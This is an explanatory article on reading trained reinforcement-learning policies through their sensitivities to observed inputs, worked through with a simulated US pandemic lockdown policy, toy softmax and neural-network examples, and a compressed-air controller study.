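# Explaining learned policies by their sensitivities to observed state variables

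## Trained policies, what they observe, and what a sensitivity is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. It tries actions, usually inside a simulation, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes measurements of the current situation and outputs an action. Researchers have trained policies that play board games better than any human, control physical machinery and, in simulation, decide how strict a lockdown should be.

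Training produces the numerical weights of a formula or neural network, but no reasons for the policy's actions. In a large network, nobody can infer those reasons by reading the weights. One common remedy is to work out how much each measurement the policy observes affects its actions. For example, a lockdown policy might respond sharply to the share of people infected and hardly at all to unemployment.

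People want to know what a policy responds to for practical reasons. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether an operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should entrust it with a nuclear fusion reactor. Any check before use includes finding out what the policy responds to, and this can reveal an input that the policy ought not to rely on. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), who trained policies for a simulated US pandemic in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, give elapsed time as an example of such an input. An official who closes schools on a policy's advice will also have to tell parents what the advice was based on.

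### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a government faces an epidemic. At regular intervals it looks at a few figures, such as how many people are infected, recovered or vaccinated, and picks a stringency level from 1 (hardly any restrictions) to 10 (the strictest). In reinforcement learning terms, the government is the agent, and the epidemic and the economy together are the environment. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026), a survey of 19 papers on infectious disease control, describes these roles as typical, with a simulated epidemic in place of a real one.

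The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, and the observation is the part of it that the agent receives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of a maze in which an agent may see only what is in front of it. Similarly, a government sees case counts but not how contagious the virus is this week. When the agent observes the whole state, the two terms mean the same thing, and much of the literature uses "state" for both. Each measured quantity that the policy receives is an observed state variable, or input for short.

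Studies differ in what they let the agent observe. *EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Rouillon and colleagues, 2020), a software toolbox for problems of this kind, gave its agent the share of the Paris region's population at each stage of the disease, two flags for whether a lockdown was or had been in force, the health and economic costs so far, and the current level of transmission. Once a week the agent chose lockdown or no lockdown. Finer scales are also common. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, June 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that most let the agent choose among discrete levels of restriction.

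A policy can be a function that always returns the same action for the same observation $o$. It can also be a probability distribution $\pi(j \mid o)$, which gives the probability of choosing action $j$ after observing $o$. With ten stringency levels, such a policy gives ten probabilities that add up to 1 for each observation, and the agent draws a level at random according to them. The expected action, $\sum_j j\,\pi(j \mid o)$, is the average level it would draw.

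After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. Eleven of the 13 studies in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review built it as a trade-off between the severity of the epidemic and social or economic cost. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. This matters in an epidemic because closures reduce output immediately but save lives later. Trott and colleagues found that transmission in the US data tracked the stringency level most closely after a delay of 29 days. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per day, a reward 29 days away keeps about 75% of its weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it keeps less than 5%, so training would do little to favor closures.

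The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. In a complicated environment the exact value is unknown, so many algorithms learn an estimate of it. Q-learning, the family of methods that Colas and colleagues used alongside evolutionary search, estimates the return from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

### The epidemic behind the inputs

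Most of the inputs in the government's case come from a compartment model, which sorts the population into groups and moves people between them. The standard version has three: susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Trott and colleagues added a fourth, vaccinated (V). For a population of $n$ people, each day's counts follow from those of the day before:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t \frac{S_{t-1} I_{t-1}}{n} - \Delta V_t$$

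$$I_t = I_{t-1} + \beta_t \frac{S_{t-1} I_{t-1}}{n} - \nu I_{t-1}$$

$$R_t = R_{t-1} + \nu I_{t-1}$$

$$V_t = V_{t-1} + \Delta V_t$$

The term with $\beta_t$, the transmission rate, is the number of new infections. It grows with the number of people who can pass the virus on and the number who can still catch it. The recovery rate $\nu$ is the fraction of infected people who leave the infected compartment each day, and $\Delta V_t$ is the number of people vaccinated that day. By convention, the recovered compartment includes the dead, who make up 2% of it in this simulation. In the model, nobody catches the disease twice and every vaccinated person is fully immune. The government's action enters through $\beta_t$, which depends on the stringency level 29 days earlier.

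An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism over one day. In a population of one million, 800,000 people are susceptible, 14,000 are infected, 186,000 have recovered and none are vaccinated. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\nu$ is 1/14, the value Trott and colleagues used, there are $0.1 \times 800{,}000 \times 14{,}000 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}120$ new infections and 1,000 recoveries, so the infected count rises to 14,120. If earlier measures had lowered $\beta$ to 0.08, there would have been 896 new infections and the count would have fallen to 13,896.

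The example also includes both a stock and a flow, which people confuse in ordinary speech. The 186,000 people who have recovered so far are a stock, an amount accumulated by a certain date. The 1,000 recoveries a day are a flow, and 1/14 is the rate that produces it, the fraction of infected people who recover each day. Two days can have the same stock and very different flows. With 186,000 recovered but only 1,400 infected, 100 people recover per day instead of 1,000. The flow rises and falls with the epidemic, but the recovered stock can only rise.

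The distinction affects how to read a published explanation. Trott and colleagues write in their abstract that successful policies respond strongly to changes in "recovery and vaccination rates". Yet the recovery rate in their simulation is fixed at 1/14, and vaccination runs at a fixed 3,000 doses per million people per day from January 2021, so a policy cannot respond to changes in these rates. The policies receive the stocks, which are the numbers of people recovered and vaccinated so far, and the claim makes sense only about those. (Elsewhere in the paper, "susceptible rates" clearly means the susceptible counts of the US states, so the wording is a habit.) A reader who took "rate" literally would think that the simulated government relaxes its policy when people get well faster, rather than when more people have already been ill.

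### Four choices behind a sensitivity

An input sensitivity is the amount by which a stated output of the policy changes when one input changes by a stated amount at a stated state. If $f$ is the output, $o$ the observation and $\delta$ the change in input number $k$, then

$$\Delta_k = f(o + \delta e_k) - f(o),$$

where $e_k$ means that input $k$ moves and the others stay put. The literature has other names for this and its relatives, among them saliency, relevance and feature importance. Whatever the name, the number means nothing until someone has said which output, what kind of change, at which states and in which units.

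Beechey and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs to show that an input's effect depends on which quantity is being explained. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but turning left would lead to the destination by a route of the same length. The arrow therefore has a large effect on the action and none on the return. The sign also gives the distance to the destination. A car that steers by the arrow alone ignores this distance, but an observer predicting the length of the trip would use it, so an input can affect a value estimate without affecting the actions. In Beechey and colleagues' view, earlier work often left unclear which of these quantities it was explaining. Even "the action" is ambiguous for a policy that outputs probabilities. If a rise in infections moves the government from an even chance of levels 4 and 6 to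 certainty of level 5, the probability of level 5 rises from 0 to 1 but the expected action does not change.

The change to an input can be infinitesimal, finite, or a complete removal of the input. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which studies a controller for industrial compressed air, takes the absolute derivative of the action with respect to each input and averages it over sampled states. *STACHE* (2025) uses finite changes and looks for the smallest change of state that makes the policy choose a different action. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) removes an input by cutting all its connections into the network, then measures effects such as the drop in patients' probability of survival.

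These can give completely different results for the same policy. For example, a government might set level 3 while fewer than 2% of people are infected and level 8 otherwise. At 1.9%, the derivative is zero because a tiny rise in infections doesn't change the level, but a rise of 0.2 percentage points raises it by five. If removal means replacing the true figure with a long-run average of 0.7%, it has no effect at 1.9% but changes the level by five at 3%. Averaging the derivative over the whole epidemic would not help, because the derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. The average would therefore be zero, even though the policy depends only on the infected share.

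A statement about a policy's sensitivity has to include the state, as the same toy policy shows. A rise of 0.2 points has a large effect at 1.9% infected and none at 0.5%. In *Position Paper*, which connects machine learning with older work on sensitivity in engineering and environmental science, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) call an analysis local if it is done at a single point and global if it varies the inputs across their whole range. They add that global analysis has no unique definition. Someone has to choose which states to average over, and an average over the first month of an epidemic describes a different situation from an average over two years.

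The choice of units can reverse the ranking of a policy's sensitivities. Suppose the expected stringency level rises by 0.4 for each additional percentage point of the population infected and falls by 0.05 for each additional percentage point recovered. Suppose also that, over a whole epidemic, the infected share has a standard deviation (its typical distance from its average) of 0.5 points and the recovered share has one of 10 points. The infected share has the larger effect per percentage point, but an increase of one standard deviation raises stringency by only 0.2 for the infected share and lowers it by 0.5 for the recovered share.

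| Unit for infected | Unit for recovered | Effect of one unit more infected | Effect of one unit more recovered | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| percentage point | percentage point | +0.40 | −0.05 | infected |
| one person per 1,000 | percentage point | +0.04 | −0.05 | recovered |
| standard deviation | standard deviation | +0.20 | −0.50 | recovered |

The policy is identical in all three rows. The scikit-learn documentation page *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* describes a real model that predicts the logarithm of wages using data from a 1985 survey. Its coefficient is 0.055 for a year of education and 0.035 for a year of work experience. But experience varies far more between people, with a standard deviation of about 12 years, compared with less than 3 for education. Multiplying each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation makes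 experience roughly three times as important by this measure.

Standard deviations are a sensible default, but they depend on the states used to calculate them. Early in the invented epidemic, when hardly anyone has recovered, they might be 0.3 points for infected and 0.5 for recovered. The effects are then 0.12 and 0.025, so infections again have the larger effect. The right unit depends on the question. Percentage points are suitable for asking what the government would do if one more person in a hundred fell ill. Finding out which input drove its decisions over the past year also requires knowing how much each input varied.

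### Two analyses with one name

Scholbeck and colleagues define sensitivity analysis as the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, where an input may be any factor that can vary, including the model's own parameters. The term is broad enough that the "sensitivity analysis" section of the pandemic study by Trott and colleagues covers errors in the simulator, not how the policy responds to infections or vaccinations. The researchers varied how strongly transmission and unemployment respond to the stringency level, by up to 15% and 50% respectively in either direction, and measured the effect on social welfare, their combined score for health and the economy. The trained policies kept their advantage over the real-world measures under most of these errors but lost it when both responses were far from the assumed values.

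In *Exploring Loop and Parameters Influence using Sensitivity Analysis with Explanatory Model Analysis*, Duggan, Howley and colleagues ran a pandemic model 50,000 times with different values for the contagiousness of the virus, the severity of the disease and other parameters. They then ranked the parameters by their effect on hospital queues. The model contains no trained policy, and government restrictions follow a fixed formula. But one of the tools they used is the Shapley value, a way of dividing an output among inputs that other researchers apply to trained policies, so readers cannot tell from the method alone which of the two questions a study addresses.

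The answers can differ completely. A government that holds level 5 whatever happens has an input sensitivity of zero for every input, but its death toll still depends heavily on how contagious the virus is. A government that tightens quickly as infections rise has a high input sensitivity, and its death toll may, as a result, depend less on the contagiousness assumed in the simulator. Robustness to such assumptions has to be tested separately, and Bolshov and Chumachenko found little such testing in the studies they reviewed.

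Changing a simulator parameter can change a trained policy's choices by changing what the policy observes. When Trott and colleagues altered the simulator, the trained policies chose different stringency levels although their weights had not changed. A different transmission rate produces a different number of infected people. That number is one of the policy's inputs, and the policy's sensitivity to it determines how much the stringency level shifts.

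## Reading the weights of a log-linear pandemic policy

If a policy is simple enough, a reader can calculate such a sensitivity by hand from the policy's weights. In August 2021, Trott and colleagues trained policies of this kind for their simulated US pandemic and published the weights with an explanation of what the policies respond to. The explanation makes epidemiological sense, but the weights are easier to misread than they look, and checking which interpretations are correct takes a little algebra.

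The study extends earlier work on income tax at Salesforce, a business software company. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained simulated workers and a simulated government at the same time, so that the workers adapted to the taxes and the government to the workers. An earlier paper on the tax work, *The AI Economist* (2021), described the results as a first step that was not ready for real-world use. It called for simulations calibrated to real data, and for policies that people can explain and that still work when reality differs from the simulation, both of which the pandemic study attempted.

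### Fifty-one governors and a federal government

The simulation has 52 agents. Fifty-one are governors, one for each US state and Washington, D.C. Each governor chooses a stringency level from 1 to 10 for their own jurisdiction. The other agent is the federal government, which chooses how much to pay residents in subsidies. Stricter measures slow transmission and raise unemployment.

Each agent tries to maximize the social welfare of its jurisdiction, a weighted sum of a health score and an economic score:

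$$F_i = \alpha_i H_i + (1 - \alpha_i) E_i$$

The health score $H_i$ falls with deaths and the economic score $E_i$ rises with output. The weight $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, determines how much output is worth losing to prevent a death. In this study, a state being "better off" therefore means better off by this formula.

Trott and colleagues fitted the simulator to US data and reported how much of the variance in the real figures it explained for 2020 and for 2021. Variance explained is 1 when the simulated curve matches the recorded one exactly and 0 when it does no better than a flat line at the average. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) surveyed earlier work and concluded that most studies never compare the simulated epidemic with a real one. Their own simulator did far better than the two alternatives they tried, but the area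 under its infection curve still differed from the recorded area by an average of 91% for the United States and 29% for the United Kingdom.

A close fit shows only that the simulator can reproduce what happened under the measures governments took. A trained policy selects different measures, so its score depends on the simulator's predictions for those, and there is no record to check them against.

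In each round of training, the agents play out the epidemic with their current policies. Each governor's policy then shifts toward the actions that raised welfare in its own jurisdiction, and the federal policy shifts toward those that raised welfare nationally. Each level's best policy depends on the other's. If the federal government begins to pay larger subsidies, closing businesses may cost a state less, so the governors' best choices change, which in turn changes the best subsidy. *WarpDrive* (2021), a paper on faster training software that uses the same simulator, describes the problem as unstable for this reason. In the tax work, Zheng and colleagues steadied training with a curriculum, which makes the learning problem harder in stages.

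In the two-level setup, the governors' weights also depend on the federal policy they were trained alongside. If the federal government had been more generous, training might have produced governors that react differently to the same number of infections.

### Results in the simulation

In the simulation, the trained policies achieved 4.7% higher federal welfare than the measures governments actually took, and 33 of the 51 jurisdictions were better off. The federal agent spent $35 billion on subsidies, compared with $630 billion under the real-world policy.

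The subsidy figure is the most striking and probably the least applicable outside the simulation. A simulated federal government can spend an eighteenth of the real amount and still score well if the welfare formula omits much of what the payments were for, such as preventing evictions or keeping small firms in business. The 4.7% is also hard to interpret in concrete terms because it is a percentage of an index that combines deaths and output.

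Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, a web page that accompanied the paper, calls the work a proof of concept and states that neither the simulations nor the insights from them are meant to inform real policy. Before publication, the company commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that a simulation has "a veneer of precision and objectivity" that can lead people to rely on it too much. A table of weights that anyone can look up might well add to that impression, which is a further reason to be exact about what the weights show.

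### The policy equation and the published reading

The governors' policy is log-linear. For each stringency level $j$ it multiplies every input $o_k$ by a weight $W_{kj}$, adds the results and adds a constant $b_j$. This gives each level a score:

$$z_j = \sum_k o_k W_{kj} + b_j$$

The softmax function then turns the ten scores into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1:

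$$p_j = \pi(j \mid o) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{10} e^{z_m}}$$

Each input therefore has a row of ten weights, one for each level. The policy has no hidden layers between the inputs and the scores, and all of it fits in a table.

Trott and colleagues trained the policy 10 times with different random seeds and averaged the weights. They concluded from the averages that the policy is stricter when more people are susceptible or infected, and looser when more have recovered or been vaccinated. The weights on elapsed time also shifted stringency strongly, which the researchers considered a defect.

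The first two conclusions are what we would expect from the epidemic model. Strict measures prevent more infections when many people are susceptible and many are infected. Each person who recovers or is vaccinated leaves the susceptible population. The rows for recovery and vaccination refer to the total numbers of people recovered and vaccinated so far.

Interpreting a single weight in the table can lead to a false conclusion. For example, the weight linking recovered people to level 2 can be positive even when more recoveries don't make level 2 more likely.

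### From weights to marginal effects

The marginal effect of an input on a level is the derivative of that level's probability with respect to the input. Taking the logarithm of the softmax makes it easy to find:

$$\log p_j = z_j - \log \sum_m e^{z_m}$$

When input $k$ rises slightly, the first term changes at the rate $W_{kj}$. The second term changes at the rate

$$\frac{\sum_m e^{z_m} W_{km}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}} = \sum_m p_m W_{km} = \bar W_k,$$

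which is the average of the weights in the row, with each level counted according to its current probability. The logarithm of $p_j$ therefore changes at the rate $W_{kj} - \bar W_k$. Since the derivative of $\log p_j$ is the derivative of $p_j$ divided by $p_j$, multiplying by $p_j$ gives the marginal effect:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial o_k} = p_j \left( W_{kj} - \bar W_k \right)$$

A level gains probability only if its weight is above the row's current average, regardless of whether the weight is positive. That average depends on the probabilities, which depend on all the inputs, so the same weight can raise a level's probability in one state of the epidemic and lower it in another.

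In an invented policy with three levels, the weights on the share of people recovered are +2 for level 1, +1 for level 2 and −3 for level 3. If the levels' probabilities early on are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average weight is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$. Level 2's weight is below this average, so its marginal effect is $0.3 \times (1 - 1.2) = -0.06$, and more recoveries make level 2 less likely even though its weight is positive.

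Now suppose infections surge and the other inputs push the probabilities to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average weight falls to −1.3, and the marginal effect for level 2 becomes $0.3 \times (1 + 1.3) = +0.69$. The weights and the probability of level 2 are unchanged.

| Level | Weight on recovered | Probability, first state | Marginal effect | Probability, second state | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
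| 1 | +2 | 0.6 | +0.48 | 0.1 | +0.33 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.3 | +0.69 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.1 | −0.42 | 0.6 | −1.02 |

In each state the marginal effects add up to zero because the levels' probabilities always add up to one. One unit is the whole population, so a rise of one percentage point in the recovered share changes the probability of level 2 by about −0.0006 in the first state and +0.0069 in the second.

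Comparing levels in pairs explains the reversal. The ratio of two levels' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so when the recovered share rises by $\delta$, the ratio of $p_j$ to $p_m$ is multiplied by $e^{\delta (W_{kj} - W_{km})}$. For a rise of ten percentage points, the ratio of level 2's probability to level 3's is multiplied by $e^{0.4}$, about 1.49, and its ratio to level 1's by $e^{-0.1}$, about 0.90. These factors are the same in every state. Level 2 becomes less likely in the first state, where most of the probability is on level 1, and more likely in the second, where most of it is on level 3 and a large share of the probability removed from level 3 moves to level 2.

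The pairwise formula also shows that the sign of a single weight carries no information. Subtracting 2 from every weight in the row gives 0, −1 and −5, none of which is positive. The differences between weights are unchanged, so the policy behaves identically in every state. Ordinary training does not favor either version, so a published table could contain either.

### When the signs can be trusted

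Trott and colleagues did not base their account on single levels. "Stricter when more people are infected" is a statement about the expected stringency level. Its derivative follows from adding up the marginal effects, each multiplied by its level:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial o_k} \sum_j j\, p_j = \sum_j j\, p_j \left( W_{kj} - \bar W_k \right) = \operatorname{Cov}(j, W_{kj})$$

The last expression is the covariance between the level and its weight, with levels drawn according to the policy's current probabilities. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. If strict levels have larger weights than lenient ones, the covariance is positive, so a rise in the input makes the policy stricter.

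In the three-level example, the covariance is −0.90 in the first state and −1.35 in the second. More recoveries loosen the policy in both, although the effect on level 2 changes sign. This is no accident of the chosen probabilities. The covariance can also be written as a sum over pairs of levels:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(j, W_{kj}) = \sum_{j<m} p_j\, p_m\, (m - j)(W_{km} - W_{kj})$$

The probabilities and the gap $m - j$ are always positive. If the weights fall at each step from the most lenient level to the strictest, as +2, +1, −3 do, every term is negative, so the total is negative whatever the state of the epidemic. If the weights rise at each step, the total is always positive.

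If the weights in a row fall and then rise, the direction of the effect can depend on the state. Suppose the weights on recovered were +2, −3 and +1, ordered from the most lenient level to the strictest. When the levels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected level changes at a rate of −0.94, so more recoveries loosen the policy. When the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the rate is +0.50, so more recoveries tighten it. Because the weight is larger at the lenient end than at the strict end, someone glancing at the row might report that recoveries lead to looser measures, which would be wrong in the second state.

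The published reading of the signs is sound for any input whose ten weights rise or fall steadily across the levels. If the weights only tend in one direction, the reading needs to be checked by computing the policy's probabilities in each state that occurs in the simulated epidemic and confirming that the covariance keeps its sign. This takes little computation for a policy with a few dozen weights. It is also a better basis for a public statement than a colored table, because it covers the situations in which the policy actually operates. Trott and colleagues warned against over-interpretation.

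Each of these derivatives measures how the policy responds when one input changes and the others stay fixed. An epidemic's compartments cannot change one at a time, since every person who recovers must first have been infected, so even a correct sign has limited meaning.

### How strong is a strong response?

According to the abstract, good policies respond *strongly* to recoveries and vaccinations, so the claim covers the strength of the response as well as its direction. Large weights alone do not establish that the response is strong.

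One reason is that a policy hardly responds to the state variables when it gives one action nearly all the probability. In the three-level example, let level 1 have probability 0.98 and the other two levels 0.01 each. The weights on recovered are still +2, +1 and −3, but the expected level now changes at a rate of only −0.11, an eighth of the rate in the first state. This rate is the covariance between the level and the weights, and its size can never exceed the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of the level is close to zero when one level has nearly all the probability, so the rate is small too.

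As in the earlier comparison of units, an input's effect also depends on how far it varies. Suppose the recovered share rises from 0 to 30% over an epidemic. If its weights for levels 1 and 3 differ by 5, the odds of level 1 against level 3 grow by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5. If the infected share never exceeds 2%, its weights would have to differ by 75 to have the same effect. To support the word "strongly", a study has to report either the weights and the range of each input, or the change in expected stringency over that range.

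Averaging the weights over 10 seeds reduces the effect of quirks that a single run can pick up by chance, but it also makes the table harder to interpret, because the averaged weights describe a policy that no run produced. If the weights on some input are +2, 0, −2 in one run and −2, 0, +2 in another, both policies respond strongly to it, in opposite directions, but the averages are all zero, as if the input had no effect. Opposite signs are less likely for infections, where the right direction is obvious, than for inputs that largely duplicate the information in other inputs. A simple remedy is to compute the derivative of expected stringency separately for each run, at the same states, and report how many of the 10 agree on the sign.

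### The weight on elapsed time

The most useful finding in the table may be a strong response to elapsed time. A governor with this response will set different restriction levels for two identical outbreaks if one begins some months later. This can work well in the simulation, where the epidemic and the vaccinations always start on the same dates, because the policy can relax or tighten restrictions at the right time without using the case numbers. In a new epidemic with a different timetable, the same response would do harm.

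Trott and colleagues suggested regularizing the policy, which means adding a penalty during training that discourages an unwanted property. A common version subtracts a multiple of the squared weights from the objective:

$$\text{objective} = \text{welfare} - \lambda \sum_j W_{\text{time},j}^2$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more a large weight on elapsed time must raise welfare to be worthwhile. The penalty also removes the arbitrary constant in the row, because the version whose weights average zero has the smallest penalty of all those that produce the same behavior.

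Making the policy rely less on elapsed time probably sacrifices some welfare in the simulation, because the date carries information there. A small weight on elapsed time also doesn't prove that the policy has stopped using the date. Once vaccinations start, the simulator delivers a fixed number of doses per day, so the number of people vaccinated tracks elapsed time, and a policy can use that variable instead.

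Reading the weights nevertheless did what an explanation should do, by revealing a problem that the welfare scores did not show. Relying on the calendar helps a policy score well in a simulation that always follows the same calendar.

### Why altering the simulator does not test the explanation

Trott and colleagues supported the policies with the test described earlier, in which the trained policies mostly kept their welfare advantage after changes to the simulator. They mention this robustness in the abstract right after the claim about recoveries and vaccinations, so a reader could easily take it as support for that claim as well as for the policies.

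The welfare test measures only how well the policies perform. If a typesetter had printed the table of weights with every sign reversed, the published explanation would be completely wrong, because the policy would seem to relax as infections rise. But the actual policy and every welfare figure in the test would be unchanged, so those figures cannot be evidence that the explanation is right.

A correct account of the weights remains correct even when the policy fails. In the runs where the policies lost their advantage, they still applied the same weights to the inputs.

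To test the explanation, one could take a recorded day from the simulation, raise only the number of recovered people, and check whether the policy's expected stringency level falls by the predicted amount. Because the derivative of a log-linear policy is exact, a small change could reveal only an error in the arithmetic or in the printed table. Larger changes are more informative. In the first state of the three-level example, the derivative predicts that a ten-point rise in the recovered share lowers the expected level by 0.090, while the policy's formula gives 0.079. The two differ because the probabilities shift as the share rises, and the gap would grow with the size of the change.

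### Later use of the simulator

To replicate the result, a team, ideally a separate one, would train the governors again and check whether the weights show the same pattern. The code description in Salesforce's *Foundation* (2020) lists materials for doing this, including a tutorial on the pandemic simulation, the real-world data behind it and a "simulation card" on its intended use. Salesforce archived the repository on November 6, 2023, according to the release page, *Foundation + AI Economist*. People can still read and copy the code, but nobody maintains it there.

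Later pandemic studies have tended to build their own simulators. Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues trained an agent on data from 186 countries and tested it in a stylized compartment model. Chen and Zilka, who do not cite the study by Trott and colleagues, wrote a simulator with random fluctuations and let their agent set closures, vaccination and quarantine separately, each on a scale from 0 to 10. They call their framework interpretable, referring to the simulator, where each measure visibly affects a quantity such as daily contacts. They describe the trained policy by its behavior over a 50-day run and do not analyze its weights.

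Chen and Zilka's results give limited support to the earlier signs. When they had the agent prioritize controlling infections, it imposed strict measures early and eased them as infections declined. In a separate experiment on measles, a community with 95% vaccination coverage needed no further measures, and lowering coverage from 85% to 80% tripled the economic losses from the measures required. Both patterns are consistent with a policy that tightens as infections rise and loosens as vaccinations rise, but neither isolates the effect of a single input. Over a 50-day run, infections fall while immunity builds up and time passes, and any of the three could explain the easing.

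When Chen and Zilka had the same agent prioritize the economy, it imposed no measures however many people fell ill, so its sensitivity to infections over that run was zero. The governors' weights likewise depend on the balance between health and output in their welfare formula, and a different $\alpha_i$ would have produced a different table.

The pandemic simulator has also been used to test training speed. *WarpDrive* moved it onto a graphics processor, where 60 copies of the simulation ran 24 times as fast as on a machine with 16 conventional processors. Three years later, *Enabling High Data Throughput Reinforcement Learning on GPUs* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented the same measurement as an example for a successor system. At such speeds, it would be practical to train with 100 seeds instead of 10, which would show how stable the signs are. Both papers report how fast the agents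 train, but neither examines what the agents learn to respond to. Even if they did, they would not count as independent replications, because Srinivasa and Zheng worked on both the pandemic study and *WarpDrive*.

The training program that comes with *WarpDrive* also poses a technical obstacle, because its policy is a fully connected neural network. Each input passes through layers of intermediate units before it affects the score of any level, so there is no row of ten weights to read. The sensitivities have to be computed from the network's derivatives or estimated by changing its inputs and observing the output.

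## Derivatives and small changes of the input for neural network policies

Roy, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients for Adaptive Pandemic Control*, read the weights attached directly to a neural network's inputs as if they were the rows of a log-linear table. The network's policy locks down and reopens parts of a small simulated city. The network had one hidden layer of intermediate units, and they read only the weights leading into it, on the grounds that the hidden layer is a composition of the inputs. For the action of closing a shop, the two largest weights in 85% of their test cases belonged to a count of people living in a neighborhood on the shop's route and to whether the shop was open. They concluded that the agent closes a shop when it is open and many people meet there.

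The conclusion is plausible, but the weights can't establish it, because the rest of the network can cancel or reverse their effect.

### From weights to derivatives

An invented policy with two inputs shows how. Let $x_1$ be the share of people infected and $x_2$ the share recovered, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Two hidden units combine them and pass the result through the function tanh, which is steep near zero and flattens out toward −1 and 1:

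$$h_1 = \tanh(2x_1 + 0.5x_2), \qquad h_2 = \tanh(2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$$

The stringency level is $y = 5 - 2h_1 + 2h_2$. Going by the first layer, infections matter four times as much as recoveries. The chain rule gives the actual sensitivity. If $A_{uk}$ is the weight from input $k$ to hidden unit $u$, and $B_u$ the weight from that unit to the output, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_k} = \sum_u B_u \,(1 - h_u^2)\, A_{uk},$$

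where $1 - h_u^2$ is the slope of tanh at the unit's current value. When both inputs are at their averages, both slopes are 1. The two terms for infections are −4 and +4, which cancel, while the two for recoveries are −1 and −1.

| Infected | Recovered | Derivative for infected | Derivative for recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | average | 0 | −2.00 |
| 1 SD above | average | 0 | −0.14 |
| 1 SD above | 1 SD above | +0.62 | −0.21 |
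| 1 SD above | 1 SD below | −0.62 | −0.21 |

The input with the larger weights has no effect in the first two states, and its effect has opposite signs in the last two. In the second state, the response to recoveries is almost zero because a high infected share pushes both units onto the flat part of the curve.

The network that Roy and colleagues used is less prone to cancellation than this one because its output weights all start at 1, although training can change them. The slopes of its units still depend on the state, so a unit on a flat part of its activation function passes on almost none of a small change in the input, however large its incoming weights are.

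For a real network, software applies the chain rule by automatic differentiation. As the network computes its output, the program records every elementary operation, such as a multiplication or a tanh, each of which has a simple derivative. The program then works backward from the output, multiplying the derivatives along each path and adding the results where paths meet. One backward pass gives the derivative of one output with respect to every input, exact up to rounding error, and takes a few times as much computation as running the network. Training uses the same procedure to determine how to adjust the weights, so every deep learning library includes it.

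For a lockdown policy with ten stringency levels, one would feed in a recorded state, let the network compute the ten scores and the expected level, and run the backward pass from there. The covariance formula for the log-linear policy carries over with one change. Instead of the fixed weight $W_{kj}$, it contains the derivative of each level's score at the current state:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial o_k}\sum_j j\,p_j = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(j, \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial o_k}\right)$$

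In the log-linear case, a row of weights that rose steadily across the levels determined the sign of the sensitivity for every possible state. A neural network has a different row at each state, so a sign found on one day of the epidemic may not hold on the next.

### What an average leaves out

Since the derivative varies from state to state, researchers usually summarize it. The common summary runs the policy, collects $N$ of the states it visits, and averages the size of each derivative:

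$$G_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f(o_i)}{\partial o_k}\right|$$

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative responses from canceling, but it also discards their direction. Over the four states in the table, $G$ is 0.31 for infections and 0.64 for recoveries. These values don't show that recoveries always loosen the policy, while infections sometimes tighten it and sometimes loosen it. Reporting the ordinary average of the derivative as well would reveal this difference. If its absolute value equals $G_k$, the derivative never changed sign in the sample. This is the case for recoveries, whereas the ordinary average for infections is zero.

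The average also doesn't show where the response occurs. The first state alone supplies 78% of the total for recoveries. The average can also be small when the policy responds strongly in a few rare states, which is more worrying in practice. If a policy reacts to the number of free hospital beds on only 10 days out of 400, with a derivative of 2 on those days, its $G$ is 0.05, less than that of an input with a small constant derivative of 0.06. Yet those ten days, when the hospitals are full, may be the ones an official most wants to know about. A plot of the derivative over time would reveal the strong response, as would the largest value in the sample.

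### A controller for compressed air

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, from December 2025, applied this average to a policy that runs the air compressors of a tool factory. The policy observes the pressure in the storage tank, a forecast of air demand over the next few five-second steps, and the current level of each compressor, and outputs a setpoint for each compressor. The researchers trained one version with a single compressor and a one-step forecast, and three versions with three compressors and forecasts of one, three or five steps. On a day of recorded demand, the trained policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller.

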